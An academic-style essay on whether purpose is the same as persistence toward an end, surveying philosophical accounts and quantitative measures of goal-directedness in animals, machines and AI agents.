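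It is trivially true that a cat would catch a mouse if nothing stopped it. The same is true of a teapot, if its lack of legs counts as an obstacle. With the clause "if nothing stopped it", everything has every goal. Limiting the test to "ideal" conditions does not help, because which conditions are ideal depends on the goal. If a dog pawing at the door wants to go out, bitter cold is a poor condition, but if it wants attention, the cold hardly matters.

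Fragility and solubility raise the same difficulty, however. Nobody can list everything that might keep salt from dissolving in water, yet chemists use the concept of solubility without trouble. The puzzles show that we cannot replace "has a disposition to" with a simple counterfactual, not that dispositions are mysterious or that purpose involves anything beyond physics. Kodaj avoids this replacement by defining a thing's goal as a state that it has a plastic and persistent *disposition* to reach. The cat with the salmon can have such a disposition, just as Martin's wire is live. The definition allows us to explain the disposition by the cat's parts, but gives us no formula for recognising it.

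### Success in a suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman tried to loosen the link between dispositions and counterfactuals. They proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. A glass is fragile if it would break in enough of the situations where someone strikes it, even if it would survive a few strange ones.

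Suppose there are a hundred ways a mouse might come out of the hole. In three the owner appears with salmon, in thirty-seven the mouse is too quick, and in the other sixty the cat catches it. Sixty in a hundred may well be a suitable proportion, so the mouse can still be the cat's goal despite the salmon. But if a bowl of cream appeared in a hundred cases, the cat might go for it in ninety-five. By this measure, cream is a better candidate for the cat's goal than the mouse.

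The proportion that counts as suitable also varies widely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win, although he might win in only one case in ten million. If we set the threshold low enough to include him, we also include almost everything else that anyone might bring about. We could set a different threshold for each goal, but if "suitable" means whatever proportion gives the right answer, the definition becomes uninformative. Tugby reports that the philosopher Barbara Vetter has raised a worry about triviality against the original proposal too.

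Ehring's bird also remains a problem. If it wounds its prey in ninety-eight attacks out of a hundred and kills in two, judging its goal by these proportions would suggest that the goal is to wound.

### A representation of the goal

Another reply, made by the philosopher Fred Adams in 1979, is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and that the feedback comes from this representation rather than from the goal itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial might represent the target temperature, so the goal is fixed even if the room never gets warm. A system can also represent something that does not exist, so the chemist can have the goal of finding an imaginary element. And if the cat has an internal representation of a mouse and not of cream, its goal is the mouse, whatever it would do if cream appeared.

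This fits human beings and probably cats, but it is harder to believe of thermostats. Tugby notes that the representation has to belong to the thermostat itself. A dial that people can read is not enough, because the cybernetic writers wanted the goal to be part of the machine's own operation. If the thermostat has a representation only in a metaphorical sense borrowed from minds, that representation cannot determine a goal.

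Suppose a thermostat's dial points to 20, but the spring behind it has slipped, so the furnace keeps the room at 17. A definition by persistence makes 17 the goal. Adams's account might give 20, because that is the number on the dial. But the furnace responds to the tension of the spring, and nothing in the mechanism now connects that tension with 20. To say that the dial still stands for 20, and that the thermostat is therefore off by 3 degrees, we have to say what the dial is *supposed* to indicate.

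Garson's *Function and Teleology* describes the general form of this problem. An account of representation has to explain what makes some representations wrong. Many philosophers say that a false representation is something like a sign that fails to perform its function, as a heart does when it fails to pump blood. But if functions in turn depend on goals, as Nagel thought, the explanation goes in a circle from goals to representations to functions and back to goals.

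One solution is to explain functions by natural selection. On this view, the cat's brain state represents mice because such states helped earlier cats catch mice. Barandiaran and Rama say that most work on meaning still uses evolved functions of this kind to explain how error is possible. This solution has a serious drawback for the cybernetic definition because it would make a system's goal depend on its history. The strip of metal that regulates a rock's temperature by accident could then no longer have a goal.

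### Tugby's realism

Tugby suggests that these attempts have the order of explanation backwards. Many philosophers who gave up on defining dispositions by counterfactuals came to treat dispositions as *powers*, real properties of things that are directed at certain outcomes whether or not the outcomes occur. A lump of salt that stays dry forever is still soluble. On this view, its solubility explains why it would dissolve in water, not the other way round.

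Tugby proposes that being goal-directed is a power of this kind, which belongs to fairly complex systems. The cat's goal of catching a mouse explains why it would have chased one. He adopts the philosopher Nick Kroll's idea that when something triggers a power, either the outcome follows at once or a process begins that would reach the outcome if nothing interrupted it. Failure is therefore to be expected. Tugby explains that Ehring's bird can have the power to kill, given the right anatomy and psychology, even if something in the bird itself always spoils the attack.

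"If nothing interrupted it" looks much like the clause about obstacles. But Tugby isn't trying to define goals in other terms, so he can refer to goals when explaining what an interruption is. The drawback is that his account helps us less in working out a puzzling system's goal.

It also doesn't settle by itself what the cat at the mousehole is doing. The cat has the power to catch mice, to catch birds and to find cream, even when it is asleep. Tugby distinguishes latent goal-directedness, which a missile has in its storage bay, from active goal-directedness, which it has after launch. So he can say that the crouching belongs to whichever power is active. Presumably one power is active and not another because the cat heard scratching behind the wall or smelled a mouse. If it had smelled cream in the kitchen instead, it would not have crouched by the hole.

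This seems to be a good answer to Scheffler, and his opponents can use it too. Braithwaite's defenders can say that a goal depends on what sets the behaviour off and keeps it going, as well as on where it would end. Barandiaran and Rama similarly require goal-directed behaviour to begin in relation to a goal. If the cat would crouch for anything small that rustles, the answer may not settle whether its goal is a mouse or a vole. But it is not obvious that the cat's goal is any more precise than that.

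Tugby's own proposal has difficulty explaining how people can try to do things they have no power to do. Ehring gives the example of Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Tugby holds that a power is directed at a *type* of outcome, and that types exist even if they never have any instances, so Smith's behaviour might be directed at a type whose instances are ruled out by the laws of physics. He is more doubtful about logical impossibilities. Mathematicians sometimes try to prove conjectures that turn out to be false, and Tugby allows that such cases might need a separate account based on intention. He regards this as a disadvantage because goal-directedness would then not be one thing.

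In a more ordinary case, a man who can lift 80 kilograms may strain at a weight of 200. He is plainly trying to lift it, but saying that he has the power to lift it and that only his muscles interfere is close to saying the same of the teapot and the mouse.

Tugby still uses persistence, along with plasticity, to distinguish goal-directed powers from simpler ones, such as those of electrons, which he thinks are also directed at outcomes. But he denies that having a goal consists only of a pattern of behaviour, actual or counterfactual.

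### Giving up early

Kodaj takes the stricter view that nothing has a goal without a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. He remarks that a rat which stops at obstacles it could overcome "is probably not hungry". That is a sensible guess about most rats, but a rat that got an electric shock at the last barrier may stop at the next one, however hungry it is.

How long people persist depends on whether they expect to succeed as well as on how much they want to. A man may look for a lost umbrella for ten minutes and for a lost passport all day. He wants to find both, but the umbrella is not worth more of his time. A prisoner who tries the cell door once and sits down may want to get out as much as one who shakes it for an hour, but he has concluded that it will not open. So quitting early does not show that the goal was absent, or even that it was weak.

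This point is narrower than the claim that purpose needs no persistence at all. Nissen's person at the door would still have walked around a chair or gone back for her key. If someone would stop at any obstacle at all, it is doubtful that he is trying to open the door rather than merely wishing it were open. The woman who stopped halfway through the Greek alphabet probably meant to learn the language, since she had found a textbook and learned a dozen letters. If she had turned back on the way to the bookshop because of rain and never gone again, there would be more reason to doubt that she meant to learn Greek.

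## Can persistence be measured without assuming the goal?

Persistence is always toward some end, so anyone who measures it has to specify that end. Sommerhoff's range of boat speeds, for example, shows how well a gun copes with moving boats, but only after someone has named the hit as the goal. An observer who can choose any end will find persistence almost everywhere. A dead leaf blowing about a yard isn't heading anywhere, but it counts as persistent if the chosen end is moving with the wind, because it soon changes direction whenever the wind does.

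Whether a movement counts as persistent can also depend on which end is chosen. Nagel denied that the knee-jerk reflex is persistent. *Living Control Systems* (2025), an article on honey bees, gives a different analysis, taken from the psychologist Richard Marken. The doctor's hammer stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh, and the muscle resists by contracting. The reflex is therefore persistent if the end is a certain degree of stretch in the muscle, but not if the end is a raised leg.

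### Powers's test for a controlled variable

The American control theorist William Powers devised a test that treats the end as a guess that an experiment can disprove. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that psychologists had misapplied cybernetics by concentrating on a system's output. A control system keeps its input, the thing it senses, steady. A driver in a gusty crosswind, for example, turns the wheel back and forth to keep the view of the car in its lane constant. To find out what a creature is trying to do, an experimenter therefore looks for something it senses that varies less than it would if the creature were not controlling it.

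The test has five steps:

1. Guess which variable the creature is controlling.
2. Disturb that variable, and record the disturbances and the creature's actions.
3. Calculate how much the variable would vary if the actions were unrelated to the disturbances.
4. Compare this with how much it actually varies. If it varies much less, keep the guess. If not, try another.
5. Stop the creature from sensing the variable, and check that the control breaks down.

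Powers tried this on people. A practised volunteer held a handle and watched four short bars of light side by side on a screen. A computer moved each bar up and down randomly and independently. The handle also moved all four bars by equal amounts, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the volunteer to choose one bar and hold it still. An observer watching only the handle could not tell which bar the volunteer had chosen, because every movement shifted all four.

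The comparison in step 4 gives a number, the stability factor:

*S* = 1 − √(*V*ₑ / *V*ₒ),

where *V*ₑ is the expected variance of the bar's position and *V*ₒ is the observed variance. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Suppose the handle's movements alone would give the bar a variance of 50, and the disturbances alone would also give it 50. If the two were unrelated, the variances would add up to 100. If the observed variance is only 4, then *S* = 1 − √25 = −4. The volunteer must have been moving the handle against the disturbances almost all the time. In this case the correlation between the two is −0.96.

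An *S* of zero means the variable is not under control, and a positive *S* means the actions make it less steady. The bar the volunteer had chosen typically scored between −4 and −9. The other bars scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the volunteer lost control of it, but covering the others had no effect.

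A more familiar kind of experiment, which looks for the stimulus that best predicts the response, would have ruled out the position of the chosen bar, the only thing the volunteer was watching. That position normally had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the handle's position. The disturbance, which the volunteer could not see, had a correlation with the handle's position of more than 0.99 in magnitude.

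The observer has to guess the variable but not its preferred value, because variance is measured around the observed average. Marken (2014) demonstrates this in *Nature of Control* with a tracking task in which a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor under a target. Someone who decides to keep the cursor an inch to the right of the target has a large error if we assume the target is the goal, but still has a high stability score. Marken's stability score is the variation expected if the person did nothing, divided by the actual variation, so 1 means no control. If we measure variation by variance, the bar in the example scores 50/4 = 12.5.

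The test can still miss a goal that nobody thinks of. Powers also asked volunteers to hold some other feature of the display constant. One might keep the first bar level with the fourth while both moved up and down, so that neither bar's position would pass the test but the difference in their heights would. Powers counted at least sixteen features that a volunteer could control, one at a time, including three bars lying in a straight line. He could list them because he had designed the display. Nobody has such a list for a falcon, so it may have a goal even if every guess fails. The test also needs a disturbance, so we could not use it to find out what the cat at the empty mousehole was after until something came out.

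The marble in its bowl passes or fails step 4 depending on how we calculate the expected variance. If we base it on how far the pushes would move a marble on a flat table, the marble in the bowl varies much less than expected and seems to be under control. If we include the slope of the bowl, the marble varies exactly as expected and *S* is zero. The formula does not specify whether the slope belongs to the system or its surroundings. The same problem arose with Perry's thermostat.

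Step 5 excludes the marble because it doesn't sense anything. But sensing is a requirement about how the system works, so the test no longer measures only persistence. Powers openly looked for purpose inside the system. He called the internal signal that sets the preferred value a *reference signal*, and wrote that another name for a natural reference signal is purpose. On his view, we can observe this signal only indirectly, through the state that the creature maintains, so persistence is only evidence of purpose. The test does not depend on where the signal comes from.

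### Counting moves toward the goal

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measured persistence and plasticity separately, using the paths that organisms take. They defined persistence as a bias toward the goal, beyond what chance would produce:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the organism closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so if the organism moved at random. An organism that always moves closer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0. The formula has no term for disturbances. Lee and McShea reasoned that a disturbance leaves the organism at some new point, so it is enough to know which way the organism tends to move from any point.

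To measure plasticity, they plotted the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and fitted a straight line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope. If every path is direct, an extra centimetre of starting distance adds a centimetre to the path, and plasticity is 1. If it adds two centimetres, plasticity is 0.5.

They tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel with more of an attractive chemical at one end. In one stretch of the channel, 14,355 of 27,799 moves, or 51.6 per cent, went toward that end. Since *R* was 0.5, persistence was only 0.03. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. When the finger was between three and four squares from the source, 85 of 120 moves brought it closer. Chance would have given about 44 per cent, so persistence was 0.48. Plasticity was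 higher for the bacteria, at 0.71, than for the person, at 0.18.

Lee and McShea warned against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different. But they concluded that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and that goal-directedness may combine several properties that come in degrees. The evidence for this is limited, partly because they calculated the bacteria's plasticity only from paths that reached the goal, so bacteria that wandered off did not lower the score. Nissen's complaint about "trial and success" theories applies here too.

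The observer supplies the goal in both measures, and in the bacteria study this choice affects the results. The channel had no natural finishing point, so Lee and McShea chose an arbitrary line across it. When they moved the line further toward the attractive end, plasticity fell from 0.71 to 0.50. If they had made the other end of the channel the goal, persistence in the stretch described above would have been −0.03, which they would have read as random movement. *E. coli* cannot use the attractive chemical as food, so someone who thinks a goal must benefit the organism would not have chosen either end.

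A marble in a bowl of syrup scores higher than the bacteria or the person. It moves straight toward the centre from any starting point, so its persistence and plasticity are both 1. But Lee and McShea say that *R* should include any forces that are not part of the pursuit of the goal. If the slope of the bowl is one of these forces, every move the marble could make by chance is toward the centre, so *R* is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The marble's persistence is therefore either 1 or undefined, depending on how we classify the slope.

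Lee and McShea intended their measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no minimum score, so they could reply that they never meant to distinguish bacteria from marbles. The measures are therefore useful for comparing, say, two species of migrating bird on the same journey, but we cannot use them to determine which systems have goals.

### Mistakes as a mark of goal-directed action

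Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that accounts based on persistence and plasticity leave out an essential feature of goal-directed action, that it can go wrong. An action has to be accurate and effective, and to start and stop at the right times. Blood clotting is their main example. A clot that forms in a cut finger stops the bleeding, but one that forms at the wrong time can block an artery, and one that forms too late may allow dangerous blood loss.

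Organisms can make mistakes because they respond to signs of a situation, which Hill and colleagues call *markers*. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, detect injury indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. A marker can be present without the thing it normally indicates, and mimicry in nature depends on this. A trout takes an angler's artificial fly because the fly looks and moves like an insect.

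This criterion excludes the marble more convincingly than a measure of persistence does. A marble that gets stuck on a crumb halfway down the bowl fails to reach the bottom, but it hasn't mistaken the crumb for anything. A thermostat next to a hot lamp comes closer to making a mistake when it turns off the furnace in a cold room. If responding to a marker is what makes mistakes possible, a thermostat seems to qualify, though Hill and colleagues are writing about living things and may not want to include thermostats.

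The capacity for mistakes does not reveal what the goal is, though. When the wall of a coronary artery tears, it exposes collagen, and platelets respond as they would in a cut finger. We can call the resulting clot a mistake only because we already think clotting should keep blood flowing to the body's tissues. Hill and colleagues start from goals they expect everyone to accept, such as getting food and avoiding predators. For them, a part's function is what it contributes now. Biologists can test this by removing or altering the part, so they do not need to know its evolutionary history.

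A mistake can provide evidence of the goal if the organism corrects it. If a trout spits out an artificial fly and goes on feeding, it was probably after food. But this evidence again comes from persistence, since the trout failed and then tried something else.

### Measures for artificial agents

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have also tried to measure goal-directedness, because many of the harms they worry about would come from systems that pursue goals. In 2020 Alex Flint offered a definition close to the cybernetic ones. He proposed that an optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. Requiring a smaller set prevents an observer from choosing "anywhere" as the target. The observer still names the target, and the system's origin does not matter, so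 a ball in a basin counts as an optimizing system.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, started instead from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do. They turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

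To calculate the score, we first choose a candidate goal, here getting the cheese. For each level of success that a mouse could achieve, we then find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and its level of skill. Next, we select the one that best predicts the real mouse, which goes toward the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's actual choices is

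0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Someone guessing at random would give each choice a probability of one half, which is a log probability of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The score is the improvement over guessing, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such cases. They also extend the method to cases where the observer knows only which variable might matter, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The score is then the highest one that any goal concerning that variable produces. As with Powers's test, the observer supplies a variable and the data determine the preferred value.

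MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it toward the edge. Scores fell as they made the agent's choices more random. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for that goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the program could search for a goal that fitted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal square, which was a narrower goal than the one the experimenters had set.

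If we let the target be the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us little. A system may also score low because nobody measured the variable its goal concerns, so they conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals and doesn't necessarily mean the system has none.

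The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. If the mouse's movements affect its meal only through where it stands, the mouse will score at least as high for standing there as for eating. This matters a great deal to someone trying to identify the goal, though it may not matter to someone asking only whether the system is goal-directed at all.

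By this measure, a marble can look as goal-directed as a perfect mouse. Suppose someone places it on the left or right side of a bowl, and we treat the direction it rolls as its choice. It always rolls toward the centre, so it scores 0.69. The score is high because we are comparing the goal with random guessing. If we compared the goal with the rule "it rolls downhill", the goal would add nothing to our predictions. MacDermott and colleagues describe 2018 work by Laurent Orseau and others that makes such a comparison, estimating the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". That seems closer to what Dennett had in mind, though the result must depend on which devices the analyst considers.

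An experimenter can avoid guessing a language model's goal by stating it in the instructions. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues used this approach to study how fully models use their abilities. They tested each model on parts of a task, estimated how well it should be able to do the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately and work out which ones make the tallest tower. If it measures them carelessly when asked for a tall tower, it is not fully using its abilities for the goal. Most of the models they tested fell short in this way, and encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference.

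Such a test separates effort from ability, which the other measures mix together. A clumsy person and a half-hearted one might make equally few good moves across Lee and McShea's metal plate. But the test gives no information about a model's goals when nobody has given it one. It also doesn't apply to a marble, which cannot take instructions. The result doesn't depend on how the model acquired its abilities.

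### Changing what the actions do

A system may also appear to have a goal only because of the circumstances in which we observe it. Suppose a mouse has always found cheese at the left end of a corridor and always goes left. Its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the left end. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the circumstances tested. They suggest that interventions could distinguish true goals from others that merely happen to predict the same behaviour.

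In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a test based on interventions. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could rearrange the corridor so that going left now leads to the right end, where the cheese is. A mouse that then goes left to get the cheese is adapting to the changed effect of its actions. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the analyst has to label by hand which variables describe mechanisms and which describe ordinary events. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer rather than measuring the degree of agency.

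This test lets us exclude the marble without considering whether anyone benefits from its movements. If we turn the bowl upside down and put the marble near the top, it still rolls downhill, even though this now takes it away from the centre. The automatic pilot with reversed ailerons also fails, but Ashby's homeostat passes if it finds a new setting.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test if we consider only the finished device, because it cannot correct a reversed connection to the furnace. But Kenton and colleagues allow us to include the process that created a system. An engineer who had known that the connection would be reversed would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat may pass if we include the design process. Similarly, a falcon's inherited steering rule may pass if we include natural selection.

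No such process created the strip of metal that happens to regulate a rock's temperature. If bending had widened the crack instead of narrowing it, more hot water would have flowed in as the rock warmed, and nothing would have corrected the fault. Including the creation process therefore distinguishes the strip from a thermostat, though even careful measurement of their present behaviour might not.

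## Is persistence what purpose is, or what purpose produces?

A thermostat and the accidental strip of metal may hold a temperature equally well. Whether they have an equal claim to a purpose depends on how purpose is related to persistence, and there are three main views:

- The *identity claim*: to have a purpose is simply to be disposed to persist toward an end, just as a triangle is simply a figure with three straight sides.
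- The *evidence claim*: persistence is a sign that a system has a purpose, whatever purpose consists in.
- The *effect claim*: purpose consists in something else, such as a need or an intention, which causes the persistence.

An effect is usually evidence of its cause, so people who think purpose produces persistence can normally accept that persistence is evidence of purpose. But evidence doesn't have to be an effect of what it indicates. A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm because low pressure causes both. Persistence might be a sign of purpose in the same way. For example, natural selection may have given falcons both hunger and a steering rule, and the rule might work just as well in a falcon that had never been hungry.

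Supporters of the identity claim also use persistence as evidence. If a missile follows an aircraft through three turns, we have reason to think it would have followed it through other turns. So the usefulness of persistence as evidence doesn't favour any of the three claims.

The main authors defined different things, and their texts support different claims:

| Text | What it defines | Claim it supports |
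|---|---|---|
| The 1943 paper | Teleological behaviour, as control by error | The effect claim, with feedback as the cause |
| Sommerhoff, *Analytical biology* | Purposive behaviour, as responses that fit a range of circumstances | The identity claim, more nearly than the other early texts |
| Ashby, *Design for a Brain* | Adaptation, as keeping essential variables within limits | The identity claim, but only for adaptation |
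| Powers, *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* | Purpose, as an internal reference signal | The evidence claim and the effect claim |
| Jonas, *A Critique of Cybernetics* | Having a purpose, as wanting or fearing something out of need | The effect claim, at least for animals |

Rosenblueth and colleagues might have objected to their place in this table, because they wrote that purposefulness as they defined it is "quite independent of causality". But their definition requires control by error, which is different from persistence. The torpedo that winches itself along a cable persists without controlling its motor by error, and a controller with too high a gain responds to its error at every step but moves further from its goal. Their definition therefore picks out something that usually produces persistence. Sommerhoff, in contrast, did not require persistence to have any particular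 cause. Tugby treats a goal as a power that explains what a system would do, which makes persistence an effect of purpose.

### Does purpose explain persistence?

Suppose a biologist says that a guinea pig keeps running back to its hole because its purpose is to get there. If purpose is persistence, this seems to mean that the guinea pig keeps running back because it tends to keep running back. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a play where a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

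A tendency can still explain something. If a glass breaks in the sink and we learn that it was fragile, we know that nobody need have hit it hard. If a room stays at 20 degrees all day and we learn that something was controlling the temperature, we know that steady weather was not the reason. But a tendency cannot explain its own existence. To find out why the guinea pig tends to run home, a biologist has to study its brain, upbringing or ancestry.

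The best reply to the charge of emptiness is therefore that "purpose" refers to the disposition to persist, and that an underlying mechanism explains this disposition, as the structure of glass explains why glass is fragile. On this view, purpose is not an extra cause alongside the mechanism. Someone who believes that the guinea pig runs *because* it wants to be at home will say that the want is part of the mechanism, but that is the claim that persistence is an effect of purpose.

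Goals also explain which actions a system takes. Nahas recalls the psychologist William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn toward a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo finds a way round an obstacle between him and Juliet. One account Nahas discusses holds that a goal explains an action by showing why the action was needed. Romeo climbs a wall because Juliet is behind it, and with a different goal he would have gone somewhere else. A supporter of the identity claim can accept this, since persistence is always toward some particular end.

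The philosopher Larry Wright made a related argument in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism* (1968), which is summarised in lecture notes at Florida International University. Suppose an animal's route round each obstacle is truly random. Nothing causes it to pass a tree on the left rather than the right, but it may still reliably reach its burrow, and we can say that it went round the tree in order to get there. Wright concluded that describing behaviour in terms of goals is not shorthand for describing its causes, even if every goal-directed system we ever find works by ordinary causes.

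The claim that purpose produces persistence is also open to the charge of emptiness if persistence is the only evidence of the purpose. If the only evidence that a dog is determined is that it keeps digging, saying that determination keeps it digging explains nothing. Hunger is a better explanation of a rat's persistence, because an experimenter can control how long the rat goes without food and then see how long it works for a pellet.

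Some arguments about artificial intelligence run the same risk by using "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, says that a system wants an outcome in this sense if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He adapts an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Soares argues that a system able to complete long, unpredictable tasks will want things in this sense, and he admits that this seems "almost tautological". Yudkowsky and Soares use the word the same way in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online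 *Resources for Chapter 3* leave open whether such an AI would have anything like human feelings. Their view has some content, because whether training an AI on hard problems makes it behave like this is a question of fact. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects, in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), that a computer only follows instructions and that its goal-oriented behaviour comes from training and is not evidence of independent agency. He may be right about agency, but trained behaviour can be as persistent as any other, and Yudkowsky and Soares's definition requires only persistence.

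An end state can also explain persistence where hardly anyone would see a purpose. Nahas's example is the equal numbers of males and females in many species, which the statistician R. A. Fisher explained. Suppose a population has 40 males and 60 females that produce 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average three offspring and females two. Parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren, and if the tendency is hereditary, males become more common until the numbers are equal. The explanation works whatever the starting ratio was. If explanations by purpose differ from this one, the difference must lie in how the end helps to explain the behaviour.

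### Wright's account

Wright tried to identify that difference in a 1976 book. According to Koons (1998), who finds the same account in the work of the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, something occurs for the sake of a goal if two conditions hold:

1. It tends to bring about the goal.
2. It occurs *because* it tends to bring about the goal.

When a rat presses a lever, for example, it gets a pellet of food and hears a click. Both are results of pressing, so both satisfy the first condition. But the rat eventually stops pressing if the experimenter stops the food, and keeps pressing if she silences the click. The rat presses because pressing brings food, so food is the goal.

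A marble in a bowl fails the second condition, since it rolls to the centre only because the centre is downhill. Wright had agreed in 1968 that plasticity and persistence are essential to goal-directed behaviour. His later account can also explain why they usually accompany goals, since an action that occurs because it works is likely to be replaced when it stops working. The account also avoids the charge of emptiness, because an experiment could show that the rat does not press the lever because of the food.

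It is harder to say what makes the second condition true, because the explanation must lie in something that already exists. For the rat, the explanation is the effect of earlier pellets. For the falcon, it is partly natural selection, which preserved a steering rule because the rule helped falcons catch prey. For the missile, it is that engineers chose a mechanism that would bring it to its target. So a system's history matters to whether it has a goal, which it did not in Sommerhoff's account.

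Nahas argues that Wright's writings allow two readings. On the first, an outcome explains behaviour only because outcomes of that kind have also been causes. Koons likewise classes the account as causal. On the second, goals explain behaviour in their own right, and we can often simply observe that behaviour has a goal. The second reading would remove the dependence on history but weaken the reply to the charge that the account is empty, since we would no longer know what "because" adds to the pattern of behaviour.

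Lowell Nissen raised several objections in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983). One is that intentional human action does not fit Wright's second condition. A man with a cold may take a useless remedy because he *believes* it works, although it has no tendency to cure him. Another objection is that the account cannot handle some behaviour directed toward impossible goals. Nothing an inventor does tends to produce a perpetual motion machine, yet he may spend his life trying to build one. Wright's account might survive if it were about the actions that make sense given a system's beliefs, but then it would need an account of belief, which the cybernetic writers wanted to avoid.

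The account also seems to include too much. Nahas mentions a stick in a river that creates a backwash, which in turn holds the stick in place. Staying there tends to produce the backwash, and the stick stays there because of that tendency, so both conditions hold. But the stick surely isn't trying to make a backwash. Requiring persistence may not help, since the stick might slip back into place after a small push. Wright could reply that staying put isn't something the stick does, but that would make it hard to explain how a cat crouching motionless by a mousehole is acting for a purpose.

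### Five cases

The accounts agree about falcons but disagree about most other things. In this table, the last column gives the verdict of someone who follows Jonas in tracing purpose to need:

| Case | Persistence alone | Wright's account | Purpose from need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Yes | Yes, through its designers' choices | No, only a derived purpose |
| Falcon | Yes | Yes, through selection and learning | Yes |
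| Homeostat | Yes | Yes, for the settings it keeps | No |
| Marble in a bowl | Yes, to a slight degree | No | No |
| Person who would give up at the lock | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if she wants to open the door |

The evidence claim is about how confident an observer should be that something has a purpose, not about what purpose is, so it has no column. That confidence depends on what else could explain the behavior. The slope of the bowl fully explains why the marble returns, so the return gives us no reason to think the marble has a purpose. A missile's pursuit of its target is much better evidence of some goal-directed mechanism, but it is no evidence that the missile has a need.

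On Wright's account, the homeostat has a better claim to a goal than the missile, if we consider only the machines themselves. A missile with its fins connected in reverse keeps turning away from its target. The homeostat, as the example of the reversed ailerons showed, replaces a setting that makes things worse. It keeps a setting because that setting holds its magnets within limits, and we can say this without knowing Ashby's intentions. For Jonas this makes no difference, since the homeostat has nothing to lose.

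The person at the door is the most difficult case for anyone who defines purpose by behaviour. She crosses the room to open the door but would give up if she saw the lock, so her steps have no real tendency to result in an open door. Wright could say that walking to a door with a key usually leads to opening it, but then whether she has this goal depends on how other people behave at other doors. On Jonas's account, she can have purposes because she is alive. But her need to stay alive does not determine that she is trying to open this door; presumably her intention does.

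The examples of the marble and the person make it hard to accept the claim that purpose is persistence as an account of everything we call purpose. A supporter of the claim has to stretch the ordinary meaning of "purpose" to cover the marble, and still cannot explain why the person's goal is to open the door and not merely to reach it.

### Are intrinsic purposes more tenacious?

We would naturally expect a system to pursue its own purpose more tenaciously than one somebody else has given it. Boudry comes close to saying this in *What Does AI Want?* when he contrasts the "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" of evolved creatures with the narrow, context-dependent goals of programmed systems.

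This may be true of the drive to stay alive, but it doesn't seem true of particular goals. Nahas imagines a mouse going after a piece of cheese at the bottom of a bowl. If frightened, the mouse may abandon the cheese and jump out, whereas a ball can only roll to the bottom. Nahas thinks this ability to change goals helps distinguish agents from balls. A creature with several purposes of its own often has a good reason to drop one, which a missile never has. A fair comparison must therefore concern the same end and account for what else the systems are trying to do.

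If purpose is persistence toward an end, then whether organisms persist better than machines is a question for engineering and biology. A disposition's origin cannot determine whether it is a purpose, though it may affect how strong the disposition is. Natural selection has exposed falcons to millions of years of storms, injuries and evasive pigeons, and may have equipped them to compensate for more kinds of disturbance than a design team could build a machine to handle in ten years. That difference would come from how much testing each had received, and a machine with enough testing might do as well or better.

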